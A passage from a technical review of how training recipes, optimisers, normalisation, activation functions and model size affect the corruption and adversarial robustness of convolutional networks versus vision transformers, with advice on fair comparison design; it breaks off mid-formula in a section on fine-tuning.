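MobileNetV3 gained 6.3 points on ImageNet-C with AdamW, and the line predicts a gain of 5.3 from its higher clean accuracy alone. Adversarial training put the transformer and the Mixer 6 to 9 points above the line, so it made them more robust to corruptions than their clean accuracy explains. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell to 57.8% under standard adversarial training, and at that accuracy the line predicts about 22% on ImageNet-C. The loss of clean accuracy alone may therefore explain the lower corruption scores in convolutional networks.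 The line is rough because it is based on only four points, but the gaps of 6 to 9 points are large.

The relationship does not hold under adversarial attack. In the theoretical model of Miller and colleagues, the linear relationship appears when the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers, and it can disappear when an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. In Tang and colleagues' results, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same clean accuracy and number of weights, but their adversarial robustness under PGD at 0.5/255 was 36.6% and 23.7%. Clean accuracy therefore can't explain why MobileNetV3's adversarial robustness nearly doubled with AdamW.

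Random noise also weakens the relationship. It disturbs images equally in every direction, including directions in which natural images hardly vary. Two networks can respond very differently to changes in those directions without differing on clean images. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that SGD's advantage over Adam was often largest under noise, although SGD had slightly lower clean accuracy. Medical images are another exception. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from a new hospital.

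*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative when the training data are noisy and contain many nuisance features, which don't help to identify the class. The paper also proved that these conditions can force a linear model to have a large error on shifted data.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), a more recent test, supports the line for ordinary shifts. It compared different sizes of DeiT3, a later relative of DeiT, and the larger models lost less accuracy on shifted images. But the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for clean accuracy, so the larger models had done better because they were more accurate in general.

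### Curvature and the optimiser

If MobileNetV3's gain on corrupted images comes from accuracy, we still need to explain why AdamW trains some networks better than SGD does. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the answer in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Sharply curved directions need smaller steps than flat ones.

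Suppose a network has two blocks with one weight each, a and b, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100a^2 + b^2\right)$$

With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, a grows without limit. At η = 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. With separate learning rates of 0.01 for a and 1 for b, both weights would reach zero in one step. Adam also adjusts each weight's step separately, dividing it by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

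Zhang and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers have similar curvature when each network is measured as a whole, but differ when each block of weights is measured separately. A convolutional network stacks similar layers with similar curvatures, whereas a transformer combines unlike blocks, such as the embedding, the parts of attention and the MLPs, whose curvatures differ greatly.

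They measured the average difference between blocks before training. GPT-2 and BERT are language models built from transformers.

| Network | Average difference between blocks |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG16 | about 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 34.9 |
| BERT | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | 83.2 |
| ViT-B | 286.4 |

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which normally can't exceed 1, so these values must be on another scale. Only the comparison between networks matters here. SGD fell further behind Adam in networks with larger differences between blocks.

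To isolate the cause, Zhang and colleagues took a four-layer MLP, which has no attention, and multiplied its layers by constants to make their curvatures differ more. As the curvatures diverged, SGD fell steadily further behind Adam, even with the learning rate tuned each time. SGD also did better on ViT-B when it started from half-trained weights, whose blocks differed less in curvature. Zhang and colleagues regard uneven curvature as an important cause of SGD's trouble with transformers, though not necessarily the only one.

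*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) restates this account and gives convergence rates for simple quadratic losses. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature in the whole network. For Adam, the number depends on the largest such ratio inside any one block. In the example above, the ratio is 100 for the whole network but 1 inside each block, so Adam has a large advantage. If every block contained the same mixture of sharp and flat directions, the two ratios would be equal and the advantage could vanish.

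These experiments measured how well networks train, so any link to robustness is indirect. Muon did best on both ResNet-18 and ViT-S in the comparison by Ruan and colleagues, so the reversal between SGD and Adam doesn't mean that each architecture needs a different optimiser.

Uneven curvature explains the adversarial training results less well. Yan and colleagues' transformers trained much better with SGD than with AdamW, the opposite of what uneven curvature predicts, although an unsuitable learning rate may be the cause. Uneven curvature also doesn't explain why AdamW made ResNet less robust, since the two optimisers should do about equally well if its blocks are alike. The harm might come from the unused frequencies that Ma and colleagues studied, or from the learning rate, since Tang and colleagues list one AdamW schedule for all four convolutional networks.

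MobileNetV3 alternates single-channel filters with 1 × 1 convolutions, so its layers are less alike than ResNet's, and its curvature may be uneven enough for AdamW to help. This is a conjecture, since the only convolutional networks Zhang and colleagues tested were ResNet-18 and VGG16. Their simplified version of the measurement takes less than a thousandth of a second on ResNet-18, so checking MobileNetV3 would take very little compute.

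### Batch normalisation

ResNet, MobileNet and many other convolutional networks use batch normalisation. For each channel, it subtracts the batch's mean activation μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

At test time, the network uses running averages of μ and σ from training. Mixing clean and attacked images in a batch can cause trouble. Suppose a channel's activations have mean 0 on clean images and mean 2 on attacked ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. An evenly mixed batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. After normalisation, an average clean activation becomes −0.7 instead of 0, and later layers must process two groups of inputs centred on either side of zero.

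ViT, MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes its statistics within each image, so other images in the batch don't affect them. This could explain why half adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of ViT and the Mixer but lowered it for convolutional networks.

Xie, Tan and colleagues tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020) by giving clean and attacked images separate batch-normalisation layers and using only the clean-image layers at test time. Training on attacked images then raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNets instead of lowering it. Convolutional networks can therefore benefit from attacked images as extra training data, but sharing normalisation statistics between clean and attacked images can hide that benefit. The gain was in recognising ordinary and distorted images,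 so it doesn't show that separate statistics also protect against strong attacks.

Batch normalisation seems to matter less when every training image is attacked. Peng et al., who studied which design choices make convolutional networks robust, list two results from Bai and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. A ResNet-50 with its activation function changed to GELU had 67.4% clean accuracy, and DeiT-S, which has no batch normalisation, had 66.5%. Both had 35.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If batch normalisation were a serious handicap in this setting, the ResNet-50 should have done worse.

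In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues also compared batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, and kept batch normalisation in their recommended design. Mixed statistics are therefore a plausible cause of trouble in half adversarial training, but they can't explain reversals that involve only clean images, such as those with dropout or AdamW.

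### Smooth activation functions

ResNet-50 normally applies an activation function called ReLU to each layer's outputs, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the image can abruptly change the gradient. This is a problem for adversarial training on ImageNet, where the attack usually takes only a few steps and relies on each gradient staying useful over a fairly long distance.

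Smooth activation functions avoid ReLU's jump in slope at x = 0. SiLU, for example, multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, its slope rises from 0.45 to 0.55, whereas ReLU's goes from 0 to 1. ViT, MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt all use GELU, which has a similar shape to SiLU. ResNet-50 usually uses ReLU, so comparing it with ViT usually changes the activation function along with the architecture.

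*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) isolated the effect of gradients in ResNet-50 by changing only the backward pass, the computation that produces them. Better gradients for either the attack or the weight updates made the trained network more robust than the ReLU baseline. ReLU therefore weakens both steps of adversarial training.

Peng et al. changed the activation function in a ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet with fast, single-step adversarial training. The last column shows accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

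| Activation | Smooth | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| PReLU | No | 55.8 | 30.4 |
| GELU | Yes | 57.5 | 33.1 |
| SiLU | Yes | 58.2 | 34.1 |

PReLU gives negative inputs a small learned slope instead of setting them to zero, but it still has a sharp corner. It didn't improve robustness, which suggests that smoothness matters and that replacing ReLU isn't enough by itself. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the improvement from smooth functions, because they should also make the test attack's gradients more useful.

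Huang et al., by contrast, found that on smaller images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet), smooth activation functions mostly did no better than ReLU with their basic form of adversarial training. They compared networks of several sizes and chose a suitable weight decay for each activation function. SiLU did help with a more advanced form of adversarial training. Smooth functions worked well only when weight decay was not applied to the scale and shift in batch normalisation. Peng et al. reply that excluding these parameters from weight decay is the correct implementation, and that smooth functions do help once this is done.

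The effect is real in some settings but small compared with the reversals. Changing ReLU to GELU or SiLU raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 to 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 points. That could explain much of a small gap between two adversarially trained networks, but not the 12-point difference between ResNet-50's and ViT-B/16's drops in clean accuracy. Because the mechanism works through the attack used in training, it also explains little about the effects of dropout, AugMix or AdamW in ordinary training.

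### Too little capacity

To resist attacks, a network must give the right answer for every version of an image that the attacker is allowed to make, which is harder than getting the original image right. A small network may not have enough weights to do this. Tang and colleagues suspect that making a lightweight network larger doesn't help. They sampled 600 networks of different sizes from two ResNet designs and MobileNetV3. Larger ResNets were more robust to attacks, but larger MobileNetV3s were not. Tang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

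Results from Peng et al. give a better idea of how network size matters when training on attacked images. All the networks below were trained on ImageNet with the fast method described above. The last column shows accuracy under attack at 4/255 divided by clean accuracy.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 41.6 | 21.9 | 53% |
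| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 52.3 | 28.7 | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 46.6 | 24.6 | 53% |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | 15 | 57.3 | 33.9 | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 56.1 | 30.4 | 54% |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 127 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 59% |

MobileNetV2 was 8.5 points less robust than ResNet-50 but kept almost the same share of its clean accuracy, so its main weakness was lower clean accuracy. The number of weights also predicts robustness poorly between families, since DenseNet-121 beat the larger ResNet-18 and RegNetX-3.2GF beat the larger ResNet-50.

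ShuffleNetV2, with 7 million weights, failed differently, reaching 50.0% clean accuracy but only 0.01% under attack, even at 2/255. It probably learned to resist the single-step attack used in training but nothing stronger. Lack of capacity alone can't explain this, because the smaller EfficientNet-B0 kept 26.9% accuracy at 4/255.

The arrangement of a network's weights can affect its robustness more than their number. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained 343 networks that differed only in the depth of their three stages and 512 that differed only in width. Adding layers or channels did not reliably improve robustness, but placing fewer of them in the last stage helped. At equal computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Their redesigned network with 19 million weights reached 54.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 52.8% for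 a standard WideResNet with 267 million. The redesign also changed the layers themselves, so the gain doesn't come from depth and width alone.

Capacity also can't explain the AdamW reversal, because AdamW made MobileNetV3 more accurate and more robust without adding weights. The network trained with SGD therefore performed well below what its size allowed. Some of the weakness that looks like a lack of capacity in lightweight networks may come from poor training.

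## How should two models be trained before their robustness is compared?

How two models should be trained depends on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers measuring what an architecture contributes should keep the rest of the training recipe the same, but those choosing a model to use should train each one with the recipe that works best for it. In both cases, the two models need about the same amount of tuning. Researchers dispute whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and the same two networks can rank in either order depending on their training.

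### The conflicting studies of 2021

Several groups compared transformers with convolutional networks in 2021 and reached conflicting conclusions. Tang and colleagues cite one paper in which transformers were just as vulnerable as convolutional networks to an attacker who knows the model completely, and two in which transformers were more robust. Later authors also disagree about the results of these papers. Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, cite what seems to be the first of them as evidence that transformers are robust to attacks.

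Many of the comparisons were unequal. Bai and colleagues criticise two of them for comparing ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with ViT-B, which has about 86 million. The training data, number of epochs and augmentation also differed. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, point to another study in which the transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and the convolutional networks were trained only on the standard ImageNet. The same pre-training helped ViT-B/16 so much in Tang and colleagues' benchmark that this difference alone could determine the result.

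Unequal augmentation is harder to correct for, because augmentation usually helps with corruptions but can reduce robustness to attacks. Transformers are usually trained with heavy augmentation and ResNets aren't, so comparing models trained this way tends to overstate the transformer's robustness to corruptions and may understate its robustness to attacks.

### One pair of networks, several verdicts

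Bai and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with a better-matched pair. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million weights, and matched the two on size, training length and clean accuracy. Both networks were trained for 100 epochs, and their clean accuracies were 76.9% and 76.8%. The training recipes still differed, although Bai and colleagues call the setup unified. ResNet-50 used SGD without heavy augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix.

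After ordinary training, DeiT-S withstood very small attacks slightly better. Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, and gave each one parts of the other's setup. The table shows accuracy under attacks of the same size.

| Network | Activation | Recipe | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | ResNet's | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
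| ResNet-50 | GELU | ResNet's | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | DeiT's | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | ResNet's | 59.9 | 31.9 | – |

The result depends on which of these four networks are compared. With each network in its usual form, the transformer leads by 8 points under PGD. If ResNet-50 uses GELU, the two are level. If both use GELU and ResNet's recipe, which seems the strictest match, the convolutional network leads by more than 8 points. DeiT's recipe can't be used for both, because adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and was very unstable with heavy augmentation.

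Bai and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks can be as robust to attacks as transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipes. But for attacks that change the whole image, the only borrowed part that helped was the activation function, GELU, which many researchers would count as architecture rather than training. Their result supports the narrower claim that a ResNet-50 with one transformer component matches DeiT-S. Even that may depend on the setup, because GELU raised their ResNet-50's accuracy under ten-step PGD by 6.8 points, but by only 2.5 in the experiment by Peng et al.

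Bai and colleagues searched for a better ResNet-50 recipe by changing the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and the augmentation in turn. The best version used SGD, a cosine schedule, RandAugment and Mixup. The transformer kept its lead on shifted images, such as those in Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs so that their textures are misleading but their shapes remain.

| Network and recipe | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
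|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S, DeiT's | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

This search favoured ResNet-50, because Bai and colleagues picked its best recipe by scores on the same test sets they reported and did no such search for DeiT-S. DeiT-S still scored higher on all three sets, which makes its lead more convincing. They also trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S, and it reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 reached 10.9%, far above its teacher's 4.5%.

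The size of the transformer's lead over a ResNet depends on what the comparison holds equal. When Bai and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scored 8.8%, but DeiT-S was also more accurate on clean images. ResNet-101, which has twice as many weights, had about the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S, and DeiT-S led it by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 3 points on ImageNet-C. Some of the remaining lead on ImageNet-A may arise because the dataset's makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Bai and colleagues still describe transformers as much more robust on shifted data, which is too strong for a gap of this size.

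### Forty-nine architectures under aligned settings

Tang and colleagues trained 49 architectures with the same recipe, as far as they could, and ranked them on each kind of disturbance. ViTAE, a transformer with some features of convolutional networks, ranked near the top under attack.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | RegNetX-6400M |
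| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | ViTAE-S | ViT-B/32 | DeiT-B |
| Worst case over all attacks | ViT-B/32 | ViTAE-S | DeiT-B |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
| ImageNet-A | Swin-B | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-S |
| ImageNet-O | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-B | Swin-T |
| System noise | EfficientNet-B4 | DenseNet-201 | ResNeXt-50 |

They concluded that transformers are the most robust family under attack, followed by Mixers and then convolutional networks. For natural and system noise, they ranked convolutional networks first, transformers second and Mixers last. Swin does better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O than that order suggests, which fits its resemblance to convolutional networks.

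None of the 49 networks had adversarial training, so the attack ranking is informative only at small budgets. ViT-B/16 came fourth in the worst-case ranking but had almost no robustness left at the middle budgets. At the small budgets, its worst-case score was 22.3%, compared with 9.6% for WideResNet-101-2.

That lead doesn't seem to depend on the shared recipe. ViT-B/16 still scored 18.7% with the stronger transformer recipe, which makes its robust accuracy 14.0%. WideResNet-101-2's robust accuracy can't exceed 9.6%, whatever its clean accuracy.

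The ranking on corrupted images depends much more on the training recipe. The next table shows ImageNet-C scores only for networks that Tang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples.

| ResNet-50's training | Score | ViT-B/16's training | Score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 41.4 | Aligned | 30.0 | ResNet-50 by 11.4 |
| Aligned | 41.4 | Strong transformer recipe | 41.5 | ViT-B/16 by 0.1 |
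| Aligned plus AugMix | 44.3 | Strong transformer recipe | 41.5 | ResNet-50 by 2.8 |
| ImageNet-21K first | 42.7 | ImageNet-21K first | 50.2 | ViT-B/16 by 7.5 |

Tang and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 handles corruptions 11.4 points worse than ResNet-50 when both train for 100 epochs with light augmentation. This deficit disappears when the transformer gets a recipe designed for transformers, so the result doesn't show that transformers handle corruptions worse in general.

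### Settings that stayed different

Even this recipe was only partly the same for every network. The convolutional networks used SGD with a weight decay of 0.0001, and the transformers and Mixers used AdamW with 0.05. The optimiser can itself change robustness, so the networks' ranking under attack doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

Copying the weight decay from one optimiser to the other wouldn't have made the treatment equal. AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times the weight decay. With the initial rate of 0.0005 that Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S, and Tang and colleagues' decay of 0.05, that is 0.0025% per step. With SGD, a momentum of 0.9 makes the shrinkage about ten times as strong, so at Tang and colleagues' highest learning rate of 0.4 it comes to

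$$0.4 \times 0.0001 \times 10 = 0.0004 = 0.04\%$$

SGD would then shrink the weights 16 times as fast as AdamW, even though its weight-decay setting is 500 times smaller.

The networks also differed in image size. EfficientNet-B0 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, B1 takes 240 × 240 and B2 takes 260 × 260. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel value can change, so a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Tang and colleagues suspect this is why larger EfficientNets were less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. In a separate test, they sampled smaller networks from three large ones and varied only the input size, and robustness to attacks fell as the images grew.

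The common limit of 100 epochs also affects the families differently. In Bai and colleagues' results, going from 100 to 300 epochs, along with the other changes in the longer recipe, raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points for DeiT-S but only 1.2 for ResNet-50. Training both networks on the same short schedule can therefore put the transformer at a disadvantage.

### Each model with its own recipe

Pinto and colleagues objected to making the two models' training as similar as possible, because this can weaken one of them, and a result for a weakened model is of little use to someone who wants the best one available. They criticised Bai and colleagues for cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation. The criticism is only partly fair, because Bai and colleagues also reported results for 300 epochs, and DeiT-S was ahead in those too.

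Pinto and colleagues kept each model's standard training recipe and used published weights, nearly all from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. They compared two transformer families, ViT and Swin, with two convolutional families, ConvNeXt and BiT (a set of enlarged ResNets). ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other artistic depictions of objects from ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

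| Network | Family | Weights (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x2 | Convolutional | 232 | 78.0 | 27.2 | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 | 78.0 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88 | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 196 | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
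| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 |

They found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and Swin. ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B on all three shifted sets, but Swin-L beat ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-A. The differences within a family are much larger. Swin-B was 25.5 points ahead of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A, although both are transformers with almost the same number of weights. At equal clean accuracy, BiT-R152x2 beat ViT-B/16 on every shifted set, the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found for ResNets and DeiTs. But BiT-R152x2 is much larger than ViT-B/16, so the result could differ at equal size.

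Pinto and colleagues also questioned whether self-attention deserves the credit that Bai and colleagues gave it. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, and trained networks to tell the two combinations apart. Either half was enough to solve the task. Randomising the digits at test time cut every network's accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, while randomising the photographs left it above 95%. The transformers, like the convolutional networks, had learned only the digits, which were the easier half.

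In their comparison, they prepared the test images the same way for every network. In an appendix, they tried a different procedure, which raised the smallest BiT's accuracy from 74.0% to 80.1% on clean images and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A. The main comparison therefore probably understates at least that network's accuracy, even though it was trained with its own recipe.

### Why the three studies disagree

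The studies disagree less about attacks than they seem to. Tang and colleagues found transformers more robust after ordinary training and at small attack budgets, and so did Bai and colleagues. The tie that Bai and colleagues reported came after adversarial training, at a much larger budget, with a modified ResNet-50. Pinto and colleagues compared accuracy on shifted images and the reliability of the models' confidence, so their results don't apply to attacks.

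On corruptions, the two studies differ almost entirely in their transformer results. Bai and colleagues label their ImageNet-C figures as mean corruption error, but their 57.9 for ResNet-50 is very close to the 58.1% plain error rate that Mintun and colleagues measured. If Bai and colleagues' figures are plain error rates, their ordinary ResNet-50 got about 42% of corrupted images right, compared with about 41% in Tang and colleagues' study. Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S got 52% right, while Tang and colleagues' aligned ViT-B/16 got 30% with about four times as many weights.

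DeiT-B, which has almost the same design and size as ViT-B/16, scored 62% on ImageNet-C after 300 epochs in Bai and colleagues' study. Much the same transformer can therefore score from 30% to 62% depending on its training, a far wider range than any of the gaps between families. Tang and colleagues' "optimal" transformer recipe is also in doubt, because their ViT-B/16 reached only 75.1% on clean images with it, compared with 81.8% for DeiT-B.

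Pinto and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the 2021 studies mostly because they included ConvNeXt, which didn't exist then. Without it, the transformers would have clearly won on ImageNet-A, where the best BiT reached 30.8% and Swin-L reached 59.5%. Conclusions about convolutional networks therefore depend on which ones a study includes.

### Three ways to set up a comparison

| Design | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
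|---|---|---|
| Same recipe for both | What does the architecture change under this recipe? | The recipe may suit one model and cripple the other |
| Best known recipe for each | Which model is better to use today? | One model may have had more data or more years of tuning |
| Equal tuning budget for each | Which model does better for the same effort? | The result depends on the settings searched and the number of trials |

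Of these designs, only training both networks with the same recipe can isolate the effect of architecture, but one recipe isn't enough. It is better to train both networks with each of two recipes, which takes four runs instead of two. If the same network is more robust under both, the result doesn't depend on which of the two recipes is used. If the more robust network changes with the recipe, there is no single answer, and the study should report both results. A failed run shows that the network can't be trained with that recipe, but it doesn't show that the architecture lacks robustness.

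Comparing models that were each trained with their best recipe is useful to an engineer choosing between them. It can't show why one model wins, because the data, augmentation and training length differ along with the architecture. It also favours whichever design has had more attention lately. Researchers had improved the training of ResNets for years before ViT appeared, and a newer architecture may look weak only because nobody has found a good recipe for it yet.

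Authors sometimes describe a comparison of published models as if the models had all been trained the same way. Rahman and Lee write that they tested 58 models in a unified training setup, but they trained only a handful and used published weights for the rest. They trained that handful using Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.01, which is 20 times the rate Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S with the closely related AdamW. Their ConvNeXt results are also inconsistent. They list a clean accuracy of 87.8%, higher than any ConvNeXt in Pinto and colleagues' study, but only 35.8% on ImageNet-A, where even the smallest of those ConvNeXts got 52.6%. The two numbers probably come from different versions of the network.

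An equal tuning budget addresses a problem that the other two designs share. Trying more settings and keeping the best raises a model's score even if the model is no better. Suppose a model's score varies across settings in a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of 16 trials is then, on average, about 1.77σ above the mean. If σ is 1.5 points, a model with 16 trials gains about 2.6 points over an equally good model with one. A new method that its inventors tuned carefully can therefore easily beat an untuned baseline without being better.

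Giving both models the same number of trials removes this advantage, but the number can still determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A averages 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and model B averages 49% with a standard deviation of 2. With one trial each, A's expected score is one point higher. With 16 trials each, the expected best score is about 51.8% for A and 52.5% for B. A study should therefore show how the best score changes as the number of trials grows. It also has to specify whether the models get the same number of trials or the same amount of computation, because a trial takes more computation for a larger model.

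The range of settings also has to suit both models. Sixteen learning rates around 0.1 would be a reasonable search for SGD but useless for AdamW. Researchers should score each setting on separate validation images, under the kind of disturbance being studied. If they choose settings by clean accuracy, they are instead testing the robustness of models tuned for accuracy, which is a reasonable but different question.

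This design is rare on ImageNet mainly because it takes so much compute. Tang and colleagues used about 20 GPU-years for their benchmark, mostly on a consumer graphics card that was already old. Running 16 settings for every model instead of one could have taken up to 320 GPU-years. A smaller study with two well-tuned networks per family would probably be more informative about architecture than a ranking of 49 networks with one setting each.

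### What a report should state

Readers need to know each model's training data, including any pre-training, as well as its number of weights, training epochs and image size. The amount of computation is also useful, since the number of weights can be a poor guide to it. Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation as ViT-L/32, despite having almost the same number of weights, because it cuts the image into smaller patches.

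The report should also say how many hyperparameter settings the researchers tried for each model, over what range, and how they chose the final ones. A sentence such as "we used the standard hyperparameters" leaves out where those settings came from. If they came from earlier work on one of the two models, that model has an advantage.

Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds. If n runs per model vary with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

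$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If each model is trained three times and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between the two models' mean scores is 0.41 points. The difference then has to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Readers can't estimate the standard deviation from a single run of each model, so they can't tell whether a one-point gap is due to chance.

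The report should give each attack's norm, budget, number of steps and restarts, and number of test images, and include results under AutoAttack or a stronger attack. A weak attack can change the measured gap between two models. Bai and colleagues' GELU version of ResNet-50 was 5.3 points ahead of the ReLU version under five-step PGD, but 9.1 points ahead under AutoAttack.

Which model does better can also depend on the metric. Pinto and colleagues used ImageNet-O to test how well a model's uncertainty separates 2,000 images of unfamiliar objects from 10,000 images of familiar ones. ConvNeXt-XL beat ViT-L/16 on the area under the precision-recall curve (68.5% to 64.6%), but ViT-L/16 was slightly ahead on AUROC (90.6% to 90.0%). AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Pinto and colleagues prefer it because, unlike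 the area under the precision-recall curve, it doesn't depend on the proportion of unfamiliar images.

Recent benchmarks report more of this, but not always in a form that allows a fair comparison. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports clean accuracy, results under four attacks including AutoAttack, and training time for 229 models trained across seven datasets and ten architectures. It focuses on the probability that a prediction stays correct under random noise, and concludes that adversarial training improves this "for free". However, like Tang and colleagues' AR, this measure leaves out images the model already misclassified without noise. The table gives the *PRBench* results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns multiply the published figures by clean accuracy.

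| Training | Clean | Stays correct, noise up to 0.03 | Correct overall, 0.03 | Correct overall, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.6 | 83.5 | 79.5 |

At a noise level of 0.03, about 8/255, the adversarially trained network scores best on Zhang and colleagues' measure, but its accuracy is 9 points lower than the ordinary network's. It is clearly better only when the noise is much stronger. Zhang and colleagues also report clean accuracy, so readers can work this out.

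*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compares four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and reports their sizes, training recipes, attack budget and number of test images. ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with SGD, while the other three trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. Without these details, a reader could wrongly credit architecture for the gap under AutoAttack, where the two transformers average 56.0% and the two convolutional networks 51.2%. ResNet-101 is by far the smallest of the four and had the shortest training. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which are almost the same size and had similar recipes, scored 62.3% and 60.1%. With 1,000 test images, each of those scores has a margin of error of about 3 points.

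Tuning and repeated runs are still less consistent. Of the two 2026 studies of Muon, only the one by Ruan and colleagues reports tuning each optimiser separately, and it also used three seeds. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tuned its models too, but it started from pretrained networks, which takes much less compute per trial than training from random weights.

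## Do the findings carry over to pretrained models and language models?

Only some of the findings carry over. Adversarial training also makes pretrained image models and text classifiers more robust to attacks, but a pretrained model can fail to learn its new task if the attacks start at full strength. The best architecture depends on the pretraining as well as the training recipe. Most of the controlled evidence on language models comes from transformers that classify text, so it supports few conclusions about chatbots or other architectures.

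### Learning a new task under attack

Fine-tuning starts from a backbone, a network that has already learned from a large dataset. Engineers replace its final classifier with a new one and continue training on a smaller dataset. Unlike random weights, a backbone contains useful features, which fine-tuning can adapt or destroy. Most public backbones had ordinary, non-adversarial pre-training, so their features are easy to attack. Adversarial fine-tuning has to change those features while the network learns the new classes.

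Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned six non-robust pretrained backbones on five datasets. On clean images, the networks began to learn the new classes in the first epoch. Under attacks at 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech (varied objects), around epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft models. Longer delays correlated with larger losses of clean accuracy at the end of training (correlation above 0.9).

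Their remedy is to start with clean images and raise the attack budget later. If t is the current epoch and ε the final budget, the budget in use is

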